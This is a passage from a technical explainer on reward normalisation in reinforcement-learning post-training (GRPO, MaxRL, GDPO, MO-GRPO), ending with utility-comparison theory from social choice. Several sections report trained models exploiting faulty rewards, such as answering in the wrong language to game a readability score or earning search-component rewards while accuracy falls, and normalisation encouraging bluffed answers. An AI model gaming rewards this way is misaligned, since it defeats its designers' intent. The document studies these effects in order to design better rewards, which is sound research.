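The term (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k attempts all fail. Maximising ln p therefore means raising *pass@k*, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, for every k at once, with weight 1/k. REINFORCE keeps only the first term. MaxRL with N samples keeps the first N − 1, which weights each prompt's gradient by (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹)/p. At 1% success, this weight is about 14 with 16 samples and 72 with 128. Taking more samples usually only reduces noise, but in MaxRL it also changes the objective.

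The researchers tested MaxRL against GRPO and RLOO, a method that matches subtraction of the mean apart from a constant factor.

- A small network learned to find its way through a million different mazes. MaxRL with 16 samples per maze did better than GRPO with 128, and with only 4 samples it did better than RLOO with 128.
- A language model with 360 million parameters trained repeatedly on a fixed set of school mathematics problems. GRPO and RLOO reached their best accuracy after about 10 passes through the data. MaxRL was slower but overtook them at about 30 passes and reached a higher peak.
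- Two models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on about 50,000 harder problems. MaxRL's accuracy on a single attempt was similar to GRPO's or better. The clearer gain was in repeated attempts, where it needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times fewer samples for the same chance of a right answer.

MaxRL assumes rewards of 0 and 1, and doesn't extend directly to graded scores. Davis and Recht also question its justification as maximum likelihood, the standard statistical method it is named after. They argue that the logarithm can be interpreted as maximum likelihood only if a question has a single correct answer.

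### Scaling over the whole batch

Another option is to subtract each group's mean but divide by a standard deviation computed over the whole batch of prompts. Every prompt in the batch then has the same divisor, so the division acts like a change in the learning rate and doesn't alter the prompts' relative weights.

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) compared division within each group, division over the batch, and no division. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with 16 answers per prompt. All three methods performed similarly, and they chose the batch version because it was slightly better and had a sounder theoretical basis. Across their experiments, normalisation mainly affected how quickly a model improved, not how good it eventually became. *Magistral* (2025) made the same comparison and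 found no significant difference in accuracy or in the growth of answer length.

These results are compatible with MaxRL's larger gains. With 16 answers per prompt, the standard deviations of mixed groups differ by at most a factor of about 2, but their means differ by up to a factor of 15, so dividing by the mean changes the prompts' relative weights much more. Khatri and colleagues also measured average success, while MaxRL's biggest gains on language models were in pass@k.

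Choosing the prompts directly had a clearer effect in the study by Khatri and colleagues. Leaving out groups with identical rewards raised the level at which performance flattened out, and so did permanently dropping any prompt once the model solved it at least 90% of the time.

Batch scaling can still do harm late in training. Many PPO implementations standardise the advantages over each batch. When the model has almost mastered its training problems, all the advantages are small, and dividing by their standard deviation magnifies them. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) found that removing this division from PPO kept training rewards about the same and improved results on problems outside the training set.

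### Tiny differences at full size

With rewards of 0 and 1, the rewards in a mixed group differ only because some answers succeeded and others failed. Many rewards also include small adjustments, such as a discount for longer answers. *Learning When to Think* (Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet, 2026) uses the term "normalization-amplification problem" for what happens when all the answers are correct and their rewards differ only in this discount.

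Suppose each word reduces the reward by 0.001%. A correct answer that is 1,000 words longer than another then gets 0.99 instead of 1.00. The table compares a group of correct answers that differ in length with a group in which half the answers are wrong.

| Rewards in the group | Mean subtracted | Also divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Four of 1, four of 0 | ±0.5 | ±1 |
| Four of 1.00, four of 0.99 | ±0.005 | ±1 |

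The mean of the second group is 0.995 and its standard deviation is 0.005, so GRPO turns a difference of 0.01 into the same advantages as a difference of 1. The model gets as strong a signal to shorten a correct answer as to replace a wrong answer with a right one. As it improves and more groups become entirely correct, more of its training goes into saving words. Making the discount smaller wouldn't help, because the standard deviation would shrink with it. (The tiny constant in the denominator helps only if it is about as large as the standard deviation.)

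Kassenaar and colleagues solve the problem by only subtracting the mean. Their model chooses between three styles of reasoning, from very brief to long. On a set of test problems, their method cut the average answer from 4,796 tokens (words or parts of words) to 2,811, while accuracy fell slightly, from 0.796 to 0.782. These results reflect the whole method, which also includes length limits and a term that keeps all three styles in use. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation would also help, as long as other groups in the batch still contained both right and wrong answers. Setting a minimum value for the divisor, as DreamerV3 does with its percentiles, would help too.

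Graded scores cause the same problem even without a length discount. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 in one group and 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 in another. After division by each group's standard deviation, the advantages in both groups are about −1.22, 0 and +1.22. In a test with such rewards, training without the division improved faster and reached a higher peak.

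Small differences in a reward model's scores may also be mostly noise. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports that when an image generator produces similar pictures for a prompt, reward models score them almost identically, and normalisation magnifies the small differences. The generator then learns to exploit them. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower limit on the noise in the normalised update. This limit is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards.

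The division can also encourage bluffing. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) notes that if a valid attempt earns only slightly more than abstaining, a group whose attempts are all valid gets a large push towards attempting. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.99, the rewards favour attempting an answer only when it is more than 99% likely to be right.

Now suppose the model attempts an answer in half of each group, and its attempts at any one prompt are either all right or all wrong. When they are right, attempting gets an advantage of +1 and declining gets −1. When they are wrong, attempting gets −1 and declining gets +1. If the model can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart, GRPO trains it to attempt an answer whenever more than 50% of its attempts are right.

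A similar problem occurs when every answer in a group fails. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studies agents that received a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. When no other reward varies within a group, the size of the bonus cancels out in the division, so making it small doesn't make it harmless. Agents trained with the bonus collapsed into behaviour that made prediction easy, while those trained without it did not.

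Dividing by the group's standard deviation shrinks large reward differences as well as enlarging small ones. *TAP* (2026) shows that if one answer in a group of G is penalised for an unsafe action and the others aren't, its advantage approaches −√(G − 1) as the penalty grows. If the rewards are otherwise equal, the advantage has exactly this value for a penalty of any size. In a group of eight, such an answer gets an advantage of −2.65 whether it loses 100 points for a dangerous action or 0.01 for being a little too long.

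## Should several rewards be normalised together or separately?

Developers often train a language model on several rewards at once, such as one for a correct answer and one for a short answer. Because GRPO divides by a standard deviation, they have to decide whether to add the rewards before or after that division.

The usual procedure adds first and applies GRPO's formula to each answer's total, w₁r₁ + w₂r₂. The alternative is to standardise each reward within the group and then add the results:

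A = w₁(r₁ − mean₁)/σ₁ + w₂(r₂ − mean₂)/σ₂.

Ichihara and colleagues proposed this in September 2025 as MO-GRPO, with both weights equal to 1. In January 2026, Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA proposed the same formula in *GDPO*, with adjustable weights and an extra step that standardises the sums over the whole batch of prompts. That step divides every advantage in the batch by the same number, so it doesn't change how much one reward counts relative to another. Some of their training runs failed to converge without this step.

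Suppose a model writes four translations of a sentence, and a program scores each for quality and readability, with equal weights.

| Quality | Readability | Added, then standardised | Standardised, then added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.97 | +0.08 |
| 0.66 | 0.90 | +1.52 | +1.71 |
| 0.62 | 0.60 | −0.83 | −1.08 |
| 0.58 | 0.80 | +0.28 | −0.71 |

Readability varies about 3.5 times as much as quality in this group. If the program adds the two rewards before standardising, the least accurate translation gets a positive advantage because it is easy to read, and the most accurate one gets the most negative advantage of the four. Standardising each reward before adding reverses both signs.

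### An exchange rate for every prompt

Standardising each reward separately gives reward k a weight of w_k/σ_k on its raw score, where w_k is its chosen weight and σ_k is its standard deviation within one small group of answers. Because σ_k is estimated from so few answers, the relative weight of two rewards varies between prompts and changes as the model learns. Adding the weighted rewards before normalising avoids this, because dividing the total by its standard deviation scales both rewards equally. The division changes how much the prompt counts but not the relative weight of the rewards.

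The table shows the exchange rates for three prompts with 16 answers each. Both rewards are 0 or 1 and have equal nominal weights.

| Correct answers | Answers within the length limit | One unit of length reward is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 2.07 units of correctness |
| 8 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 1 unit |
| 1 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 0.48 units |

For rewards of 0 and 1 and very large groups, we can work out the objective behind these updates. If p_k is the share of answers that earn reward k, the average update from that reward is w_k∇p_k/√(p_k(1 − p_k)). The derivation for a single reward then applies to each term, so training maximises the average over prompts of

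2w₁ arcsin √p₁ + 2w₂ arcsin √p₂.

If the two rewards are normalised separately and weighted equally, raising the share of short answers from 95% to 100% counts as much as raising accuracy from 50% to 72%. If the raw rewards were added with equal weights, it would count only as much as raising accuracy from 50% to 55%. Separate normalisation boosts the length reward less when groups are small, because many small groups contain only short answers.

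Separate normalisation makes the scale of each reward irrelevant, because any constant factor cancels. Ichihara and colleagues count this as an advantage, because reward models produce scores in arbitrary units. But it also erases a scale chosen on purpose, so the designer has to express any priorities through weights applied after normalisation.

### Noise and loopholes

Separate normalisation is easiest to defend when a reward's large spread is just noise. Ichihara and colleagues tested such a case in a simulated game with 50 slot machines. Each machine had a hidden quality, and each pull gave three rewards equal to that quality plus noise, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. They subtracted a tenth of the first reward from the second, so the two partly conflicted. GRPO and Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, learned the two less noisy rewards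 slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO improved all three.

All three rewards favour the same machines on average, so the agent doesn't have to trade one off against another, and the game only tests how well each method handles noise. If the agent tries every machine equally often, one unit of quality raises the sum of the raw rewards by 2.9, while the noise in that sum is about 9.1. Standardising each reward separately changes these figures to 1.63 and 0.72, which makes the signal-to-noise ratio seven times as high. The agent then needs about a fiftieth as many samples to tell two machines apart.

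Their translation experiments involve a real trade-off between translation quality and readability. They trained small language models to translate from English into Japanese, with one reward for each objective. They also had another language model, not used in training, compare the results with the original model's translations. The table shows the results for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

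| | Quality | Readability | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 36% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 43% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 69% |

The readability score penalised difficult Japanese words, so a model trained with GRPO could score well by not writing in Japanese. In one example it answered in English and scored 0.99. The same thing happened in translation into Chinese, where the share of outputs that weren't in Chinese rose from 15% to 69% under GRPO but fell to 6% under MO-GRPO.

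The researchers then closed the loophole by heavily penalising any output that wasn't in Chinese. The judge now preferred GRPO's translations to the original model's 72% of the time, up from 33%. For MO-GRPO, the figure rose from 72% to 74%. Most of the difference between the two methods had therefore come from a faulty reward. Separate normalisation had limited the damage by giving that reward less weight, but it made little difference once the fault was fixed.

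A shift towards readability wasn't always harmful. Training a model specialised in Japanese with GRPO lowered quality from 0.66 to 0.62 and raised readability from 0.70 to 0.86, but the judge still preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's 66% of the time. With MO-GRPO, the judge preferred them 77% of the time.

In a third experiment, on following instructions, a reward model that tends to favour long answers conflicted with a reward for staying close to a reference length. MO-GRPO left both scores almost unchanged. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when two conflicting objectives both matter. Another reading is that training achieved very little because the two rewards pulled equally in opposite directions. The better reading depends on how much of one reward the designer would trade for the other, and weighting standardised scores equally doesn't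 determine that.

### The collapse argument

Liu and colleagues defend separate normalisation for a different reason, which is that GRPO discards information. Suppose a model gives two answers to a prompt and can earn two rewards of 0 or 1. If one answer earns nothing and the other earns one reward, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 (using the sample standard deviation). If the better answer earns both rewards, GRPO gives the same advantages. Standardising each reward separately gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second, so an answer that earns both rewards is reinforced more strongly.

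Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation also distinguishes these cases, with advantages of ±0.5 and ±1. Liu and colleagues say this helps only a little when there are more answers or rewards. They count the distinct sets of advantages each method can produce, and GDPO produces far more than the others.

That count is a poor measure of quality. If a designer values correctness and format equally, an answer with only the right content should get the same advantage as one with only the right format. GDPO often gives them different advantages, because it gives more weight to whichever reward varies less within the group. It also fails to recover some distinctions. When every answer earns exactly one of two equally weighted rewards, its two standardised scores are opposites and add up to zero. Liu and colleagues cite a group like this as one where GDPO preserves differences,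 but it does so only before the scores are added.

Their experiments are better evidence. In the first, they trained models to call software tools. One reward was 1 if the output had the required format and 0 otherwise, and the other ranged from −3 to 3 depending on whether the model called the right tools with the right settings. The table gives averages over five runs for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

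| | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

With a model twice as large, GDPO's lead over GRPO shrank to 1.7 percentage points in accuracy and 0.6 in format.

The version without division never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, but another possible explanation is that the two versions of GRPO weight prompts differently. For any one prompt, both give format and correctness the same relative influence. But when the answers to a prompt differ only in format, their total rewards have a standard deviation of at most about 0.6, and dividing by it magnifies the difference. Without the division, such a prompt counts for much less than one where correctness varies by several points. Magnifying small differences does harm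 when the difference is a tiny length discount, but here it may have taught the model the format.

The second experiment used competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another of 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. The results below are for AIME, the hardest of five sets of test problems, with the share of answers over the limit in brackets.

| | Original model | GRPO | GDPO |
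|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion parameters | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

Across the three models and five problem sets, GDPO kept more answers within the limit than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and equal in one, though many differences were below one percentage point. On AIME, both methods made answers much shorter but less accurate than the original model's, and GDPO reduced accuracy less.

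A third experiment, on programming, added a reward for code that runs without errors. With all three rewards, the two methods' programs passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO's had fewer errors and its answers exceeded the length limit less often on all four test sets.

### Why changing the weight had so little effect

In the mathematics experiment, both methods reached an almost perfect length score within about 100 training steps, while accuracy fell. Liu and colleagues therefore tried to prioritise correctness in the 7-billion-parameter model by keeping the correctness weight at 1 and lowering the length weight. At length weights of 0.75 and 0.5, the share of AIME answers over the length limit changed by less than half a percentage point under GRPO and by at most 1.3 points under GDPO. The share clearly rose only at a length weight of 0.25.

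They explain that a model tends to pursue the easier reward, whatever the weights. Simple arithmetic suggests why even a perfect optimiser might react so little to the weights. Suppose a model's long answers to a problem are right 60% of the time, and so earn 0.6 on average. A short answer that is right with probability q earns q + w on average, where w is the weight on length. Short answers earn more whenever q exceeds 0.6 − w. With w at 1 or 0.75, they earn more even if they are never right.

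The researchers then changed the rule so that an answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct. A short answer now earns q(1 + w) on average, which is more than a long one earns only when q exceeds 0.6/(1 + w). The table shows how accurate short answers must be to earn more than long ones.

| Weight on length | Length reward for any short answer | Length reward only if correct |
|---|---|---|
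| 1 | 0% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 35% | 48% |

Reducing the weight makes little difference under the original rule until the weight is quite small, but each reduction raises the threshold by a few percentage points under the conditional rule.

Under GDPO there is a further reason. If half of 16 answers are right and one of the right answers is too long, that answer's advantage is +1 for correctness and −3.87 for length. At a length weight of 0.5 the total is −0.94, so training pushes the model away from a correct answer. At 0.25 the total is +0.03. This change of sign matches the point where behaviour changed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO responded to the weights in much the same way, although under GRPO the long answer's advantage changes sign at a weight of 0.53.

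With the conditional reward, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of answers over the limit, as one would expect. At a weight of 1, the conditional reward raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the original model's 55.4%, but it also raised the share of answers over the limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. GRPO's accuracy rose less, to 53.3%, and 29.2% of its answers were over the limit.

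Under this rule, the model earns nothing for a short wrong answer. Correctness also becomes more valuable, since a correct short answer now earns 1 + w more than a wrong one instead of 1 more. Liu and colleagues write that the rule forces the model to maximise the more important reward first, but that is too strong, because at a weight of 1 the model in the example still earns more on average with short answers that are right 31% of the time than with long ones that are right 60% of the time.

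A conditional reward needs a threshold, which is awkward when answers can be partly correct. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a smooth version for a model that answers questions by searching. The first reward was a weighted sum of five components: a score from 0 to 1 for overlap with the right answer, a bonus for using the retrieved text, and penalties for excessive searches, repeated searches and malformed commands. After 1,000 steps, the training score had risen to about 0.5, but accuracy on separate test questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. The model was earning reward from the easier components without answering correctly.

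Verma then multiplied the other four components by f/(1 + e^−f). This factor is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for one with f = 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect one. Verma reports that the model stopped exploiting the easy components.

### Losing the main objective among the others

Verma also tried standardising the components separately, using a method called GDPO that differs from NVIDIA's method of the same name. None of the four attempts did better than the gated sum. Verma attributes this to correlation between the components. Searching well tends to improve both the answer and its grounding in the retrieved text, but it also uses more resources, so the standardised signals partly cancel and the correctness signal weakens.

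The algebra supports the point about dilution. If five uncorrelated components are standardised and weighted equally, each has a correlation of only 1/√5, or 0.45, with the total. A designer who cares mainly about correctness would want its correlation to be much higher. The experimental evidence is thin, though, because one of the four runs crashed, another ran out of memory, and the runs differed in more than the normalisation. The gate had also already tied the other components to correctness, so separate normalisation had less to fix.

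A related problem arises late in training. As a 0-or-1 reward approaches its maximum, its standard deviation shrinks, so separate normalisation gives it more weight just when there is least left to gain. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, counter this by multiplying each weight by

(1 − s)^γ,

where s is the reward's average over the batch, as a fraction of its range, and γ here is an adjustable exponent, not a discount factor. Suppose the length reward averages 0.95 and the correctness reward 0.5. With γ = 0.75, the weight on length relative to correctness falls to 18% of its nominal value. If every prompt has the same success rate p, an exponent of 0.5 exactly cancels the growth near the maximum, because √(1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) = 1/√p, which approaches 1 as p does.

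In mathematics, this method was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, but it produced more answers over the length limit in 10. These results come from one training run per setting. Wang and colleagues also compared several methods on a 7-billion-parameter model, with two or three runs each. The table includes SAW, another recent method, which adjusts the weights according to how much each reward varies.

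| | Average accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
| Saturation-aware weights | 49.9% | 856 |

Training with GDPO produced shorter and more accurate answers than training with GRPO. This result supports separate normalisation, and it comes from outside the team that proposed GDPO. Saturation-aware weights improved on GDPO's result, keeping the original model's accuracy with less than half the tokens. Their lead over SAW is about as large as the variation between runs, so it may be due to chance.

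The adjustment relies on each reward's distance from its maximum, which can overstate the room for improvement. If some problems are too hard for the model, the correctness reward can never reach its maximum and keeps a high weight even when the model has nothing more to learn. The method also doesn't guarantee that a nearly perfect score will stay that way, although the objective's weight rises again if its score drops.

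### Fixing the scale before training

Another solution is to measure the spread of each reward only once. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for a medical chatbot at Alibaba in *Quark Medical Alignment*. Before reinforcement learning, they sampled many responses from the starting model and recorded the mean and standard deviation of each reward. They normalised each reward with these fixed values throughout training and clipped the results, for instance at five standard deviations. If the weights also stay fixed, the exchange rate between two rewards is the same for every prompt and training step, except where clipping applies, so the designer can calculate it in advance.

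Ichihara and colleagues tested frozen statistics in their translation task. The frozen statistics did almost as well as MO-GRPO, and the model didn't exploit the readability score. This suggests that most of the benefit came from putting the two rewards on a reasonable scale, not from recalculating that scale for every prompt. However, someone has to collect the statistics beforehand, and Ichihara and colleagues warn that training can become unstable because the spread of scores differs between kinds of text.

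Xu and colleagues tried continually adjusting the weights so that every reward always contributed the same share of the total, but training oscillated. By their account, formatting scores rose quickly because formatting is easy to learn, so the program cut the weight on formatting and raised the weight on harder objectives. Formatting then got worse, its weight went back up, and the cycle repeated. Between steps 200 and 400, the model's use of image search collapsed.

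They replaced this scheme with weights that rise when a score is far below its target or suggests a safety risk, and fall when two rewards overlap. On 100 difficult questions, doctors preferred the new version's answers in 32 cases and the old version's in 15, with 53 ties. Severe errors fell from 21 to 9. Both versions used frozen statistics, so this comparison tests the weights and not the freezing.

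Engineers can also keep the relative scale the designer chose and still treat the rewards separately. Munn and colleagues divide all of their simulated robots' reward terms by the same number, but calculate a separate gradient for each term. If a secondary term, such as saving energy, would push the policy against the main task, they remove the conflicting part of its gradient. For example, if the task's gradient is (1, 0) and the energy gradient is (−0.5, 1), the energy gradient becomes (0, 1), which no longer opposes the task but can still save energy in other ways.

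Across 13 standard robot tasks, this method scored 4.6% higher on average than ordinary PPO, with larger gains in tasks where the gradients conflicted more. The improvement came from changing the direction of the updates, which no choice of divisor can do. But the method gives the main task a priority that the original weights didn't, so it doesn't exactly maximise the designer's weighted sum.

A designer can also wait until after training to choose how to weight the rewards. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, train a single language model for many sets of weights and state the weights in the prompt, for instance 80% harmless and 20% helpful. Training gradually shifts towards the weights under which the model does worst. Finding those weights requires comparing rewards on different scales, so the method replaces each reward with its approximate rank within the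 batch.

When Lee and colleagues rescaled the rewards using their range from lowest to highest instead of their ranks, the trade-offs the model could reach changed little. However, the rescaled scores only determine which weights to train on. The model learns from a weighted sum of the raw rewards, so the experiment can't show how to normalise those. For the same reason, the 80% and 20% in the prompt apply to whatever units the two reward models use.

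### Choosing a procedure

If the designer has deliberately set the exchange rate between rewards, the program should add the rewards first and then normalise the total. For example, a medical chatbot might lose 100 points for dangerous advice and 1 point for a rude reply. If one answer in a group of 16 is dangerous and another is rude, adding first gives the dangerous one an advantage of −3.87 and the rude one +0.22. Separate normalisation gives both −3.61, so the designer would have to use weights to restore the hundredfold difference.

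If the scores come from reward models with arbitrary units, adding them before normalising makes the exchange rate between them an accident of how each model was trained. Normalising each score separately with frozen statistics is a sensible default, since it removes the effect of the arbitrary units and keeps the exchange rate the same for every prompt. Standardising within each group makes more sense when scores aren't comparable between prompts, for example because a readability score varies far more on legal texts than on recipes for reasons unrelated to readability. The designer then accepts a different exchange rate for each prompt because a fixed one would mean little.

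Normalising rewards together or separately doesn't help much when one reward is worthless without another. A short wrong answer has no value to someone who wants a correct one, and lowering the weight on brevity reduces the reward for that answer but doesn't remove it. It is better to change the reward itself, as Liu and colleagues did, and then choose the normalisation.

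## Is there a correct common scale for different objectives?

When rewards come in arbitrary units, every way of normalising them also sets how they trade off against each other. Economists and philosophers have long faced the same problem in comparing people's preferences, which also have no natural unit.

Suppose Alice and Bob are choosing a restaurant. Alice's utilities are 3 for Thai food and 1 for pizza, and Bob's are 0 and 1, so Thai food has the higher total, 3 against 2. But utilities are unique only up to a positive affine transformation, so 0 and 10 describe Bob's preferences just as well as 0 and 1. With those numbers, pizza has the higher total, 11 against 3. Adding 10 to both of Bob's utilities wouldn't change the choice, because it would raise both totals equally. Choosing by total utility therefore requires knowing the size of Bob's unit relative to Alice's.

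*Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) gives a version of a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that everyone's preferences, and society's, satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that society prefers one option to another whenever somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other. If people's preferences are also sufficiently distinct, society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, with positive weights. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Choosing them means choosing a compromise, because maximising the sum selects the point on the Pareto frontier where the slope matches the weights (*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, 2023).

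The same problem arises for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism by the average. A plan that quadruples the population and halves average wellbeing is right under the first theory, since the total doubles, and wrong under the second. Someone who finds both theories equally likely might want to choose the act with the highest expected value across them, but to do that they have to know whether the plan is more wrong under average utilitarianism than it is right under total utilitarianism.

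### Three ways to set the unit

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, study rules that set some statistic of the utilities, taken over a set of options, to the same value for every person or theory. The main candidates are:

- *Minimum to maximum*, or range scaling: U = (u − min)/(max − min)
- *Mean to maximum*: U = (u − mean)/(max − mean)
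- *Equal variance*: U = (u − mean)/standard deviation

Only the divisors affect the comparison.

The researcher Stuart Armstrong worked on these rules with the same three philosophers. In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, Armstrong (2019) interprets most of them as the most utility you would give up to make your own decisions. If your worst enemy would otherwise make them all, that amount is max − min, the divisor in range scaling. If a random process would otherwise make them, it is max − mean. Armstrong finds no such interpretation for equal variance, which depends on squared differences.

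In an earlier post, *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong favours mean to maximum on intuitive grounds, since an agent's job is to move the outcome from random to best. But this rule treats mirror-image theories differently. Suppose a theory values nine options at 0 and one at −10. The mean is −1 and the maximum is 0, so the divisor is 1 and the bad option lies 10 units below the rest after scaling. If the last option is worth +10 instead, the mean is 1 and the maximum is 10, so the divisor is 9 and the gap is only 1.1 units. The theory with one terrible option gets nine times the influence of the theory with one wonderful option, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues see no reason for that difference.

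### Equal say

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge the rules by a principle of *equal say*, under which theories that someone finds equally likely should have equal influence on what that person does. Suppose we put average and total utilitarianism on one scale by assuming that they assign the same value to any world with a single inhabitant. In a world of billions, the options in almost every decision about population then differ far more in value under total utilitarianism, so it determines the choice even if it is much less likely to be right.

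Range scaling can also give a theory too much influence. In one of their examples, Sophie could save her family by lying to a murderer. She gives 99% credence to a utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. After range scaling, lying is a full unit worse than not lying under the absolutist theory. If saving four people is worth four happy lives, lying is better by only 4/20,000,000,000 of a unit under utilitarianism. Range scaling therefore implies that Sophie shouldn't lie, even if her credence in absolutism were one in a hundred million.

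Equal variance helps because most options differ by far less than ten billion lives. Suppose the standard deviation of the utilitarian values is 10 lives (an invented figure), and half of all options break the absolutist rule. Saving four people then counts for 0.4 and the lie for 2. Weighting these by Sophie's credence in each theory gives about 0.40 and 0.02, so she should lie. In general, if a share p of options is forbidden, breaking the rule counts for 1/√(p(1 − p)), the same factor by which GRPO favours very hard and very easy prompts. A very rare prohibition can therefore still outweigh saving the four people. If only one option in a million is forbidden, the lie counts for 1,000 before weighting, and Sophie shouldn't lie.

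Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also give two formal arguments. The first represents a theory's utilities for n options as a point in n-dimensional space. A theory that is indifferent between all options lies on the line (a, a, …, a) and has no influence on the choice, so a theory's distance from that line can measure its influence. The squared distance to a point on the line is Σ(uᵢ − a)², which is smallest when a is the mean. The distance to the line is therefore √n times the standard deviation, so theories at equal distances have equal variance.

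This depends on measuring distance in the Euclidean way. If distance means the largest difference on any single option, the same argument leads to range scaling. If distance means the sum of the differences, the argument leads to equalising the average distance from the median. The paper describes the Euclidean version as the most natural, because it treats all directions alike, but acknowledges that it isn't obviously correct.

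The other argument is based on voting power. Suppose we know nothing about how the other theories rank the options, and we add a tiny credence p to theory T. This changes the choice from B to A only if B was ahead by less than about p × [T(A) − T(B)], and for small p the chance of that is proportional to the gap T(A) − T(B). Measured by T, the improvement is that same gap. The expected improvement is therefore proportional to the gap squared, and the average squared gap between two random options is twice the variance. So a little extra credence produces the same expected improvement for each theory only if their variances are equal. If we count only how often the extra credence changes the decision, not how much it improves the outcome, the average gap has to be equal instead.

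### The axiomatic case for range scaling

Kenneth Arrow proved that no reasonable rule can combine people's rankings if society's ranking of two options may depend only on how people rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) argue in *Relative Utilitarianism* that this condition must be dropped, because learning that Alice prefers x to y more strongly than Bob prefers y to x requires comparing x and y with other options. They consider preferences over lotteries and weaken Arrow's axioms, mainly so that the strength of preferences can count. The only rule that satisfies the weakened axioms is to scale each person's utilities from 0 to 1 and add them up, which economists call *relative utilitarianism*.

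Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, reach the same rule from simpler axioms. They start with an exchange rate between two people. If a planner moves a little probability from Bob's worst outcome to his best, how much has to move from Alice's best outcome to her worst before the planner is indifferent? Besides the assumptions of Harsanyi's theorem, they require three things:

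- *Separability*: the rate between Alice and Bob depends only on their own preferences. This excludes extra weight for people whose tastes are unusual.
- *Invariance*: the rate stays the same if people change their minds only about redundant options, which everyone regards as equivalent to some lottery over the others.
- *Anonymity*: the planner treats everyone alike.

Separability makes each person's weight depend on that person's preferences alone. Invariance makes the weight constant, and anonymity makes all the weights equal, so the rate is always 1. The proof requires at least three people, and more than six times as many options as people. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) extends the approach to people who also disagree about probabilities, in which case society averages their beliefs and adds their range-scaled utilities.

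Equal variance violates invariance. If someone's utilities for three options change from 0, 0.5 and 1 to 0, 1 and 1, the range stays at 1 but the standard deviation rises from 0.41 to 0.47. The choice between the two rules therefore depends largely on whether feelings about middling options should affect a person's weight. Ignoring them satisfies an attractive axiom, but it is also why the absolutist theory had so much weight in Sophie's case.

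Karni and Weymark give an even shorter argument. They measure strength of preference in probabilities: if Alice finds pizza exactly as good as a 70% chance of her best outcome and a 30% chance of her worst, its utility for her is 0.7. They then assume that when two people disagree with equal strength, and nobody else cares, society should be indifferent. If Alice gains 0.1 and Bob loses 0.1, society is indifferent only if their utilities have equal weight. This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that 0.1 for Alice is comparable to 0.1 for Bob. Karni and Weymark call this an ethical judgement, which treats people as having equal capacities for wellbeing even if they do not.

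Armstrong tests the rules for other properties:

| | Range | Mean to maximum | Equal variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same unit when all preferences are reversed | Yes | No | Yes |
| Same unit when an option is duplicated | Yes | No | No |
| Same unit when an irrelevant fact is added | Yes | Yes | No |

Armstrong considers the last failure a big worry. Suppose an agent will face one of two decisions, each with probability one half. One affects only objective A, the other only objective B, and each is a choice between scoring 0 and 1. If the proposal for the second decision may arrive in red or blue ink, the agent can let its choice depend on the colour. This adds policies that score 0 on B for one colour and 1 for the other. With all policies equally likely, the standard deviation for B falls by a factor of √2, so B gains 41% more weight. Assigning probabilities to policies in a way that ignores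 ink would avoid this, but somebody would have to know beforehand which facts are irrelevant.

Range scaling passes all three tests, which surprised Armstrong, who had called it the "dumbest" method. He still concludes that no rule is better in every way.

### An option nobody would choose

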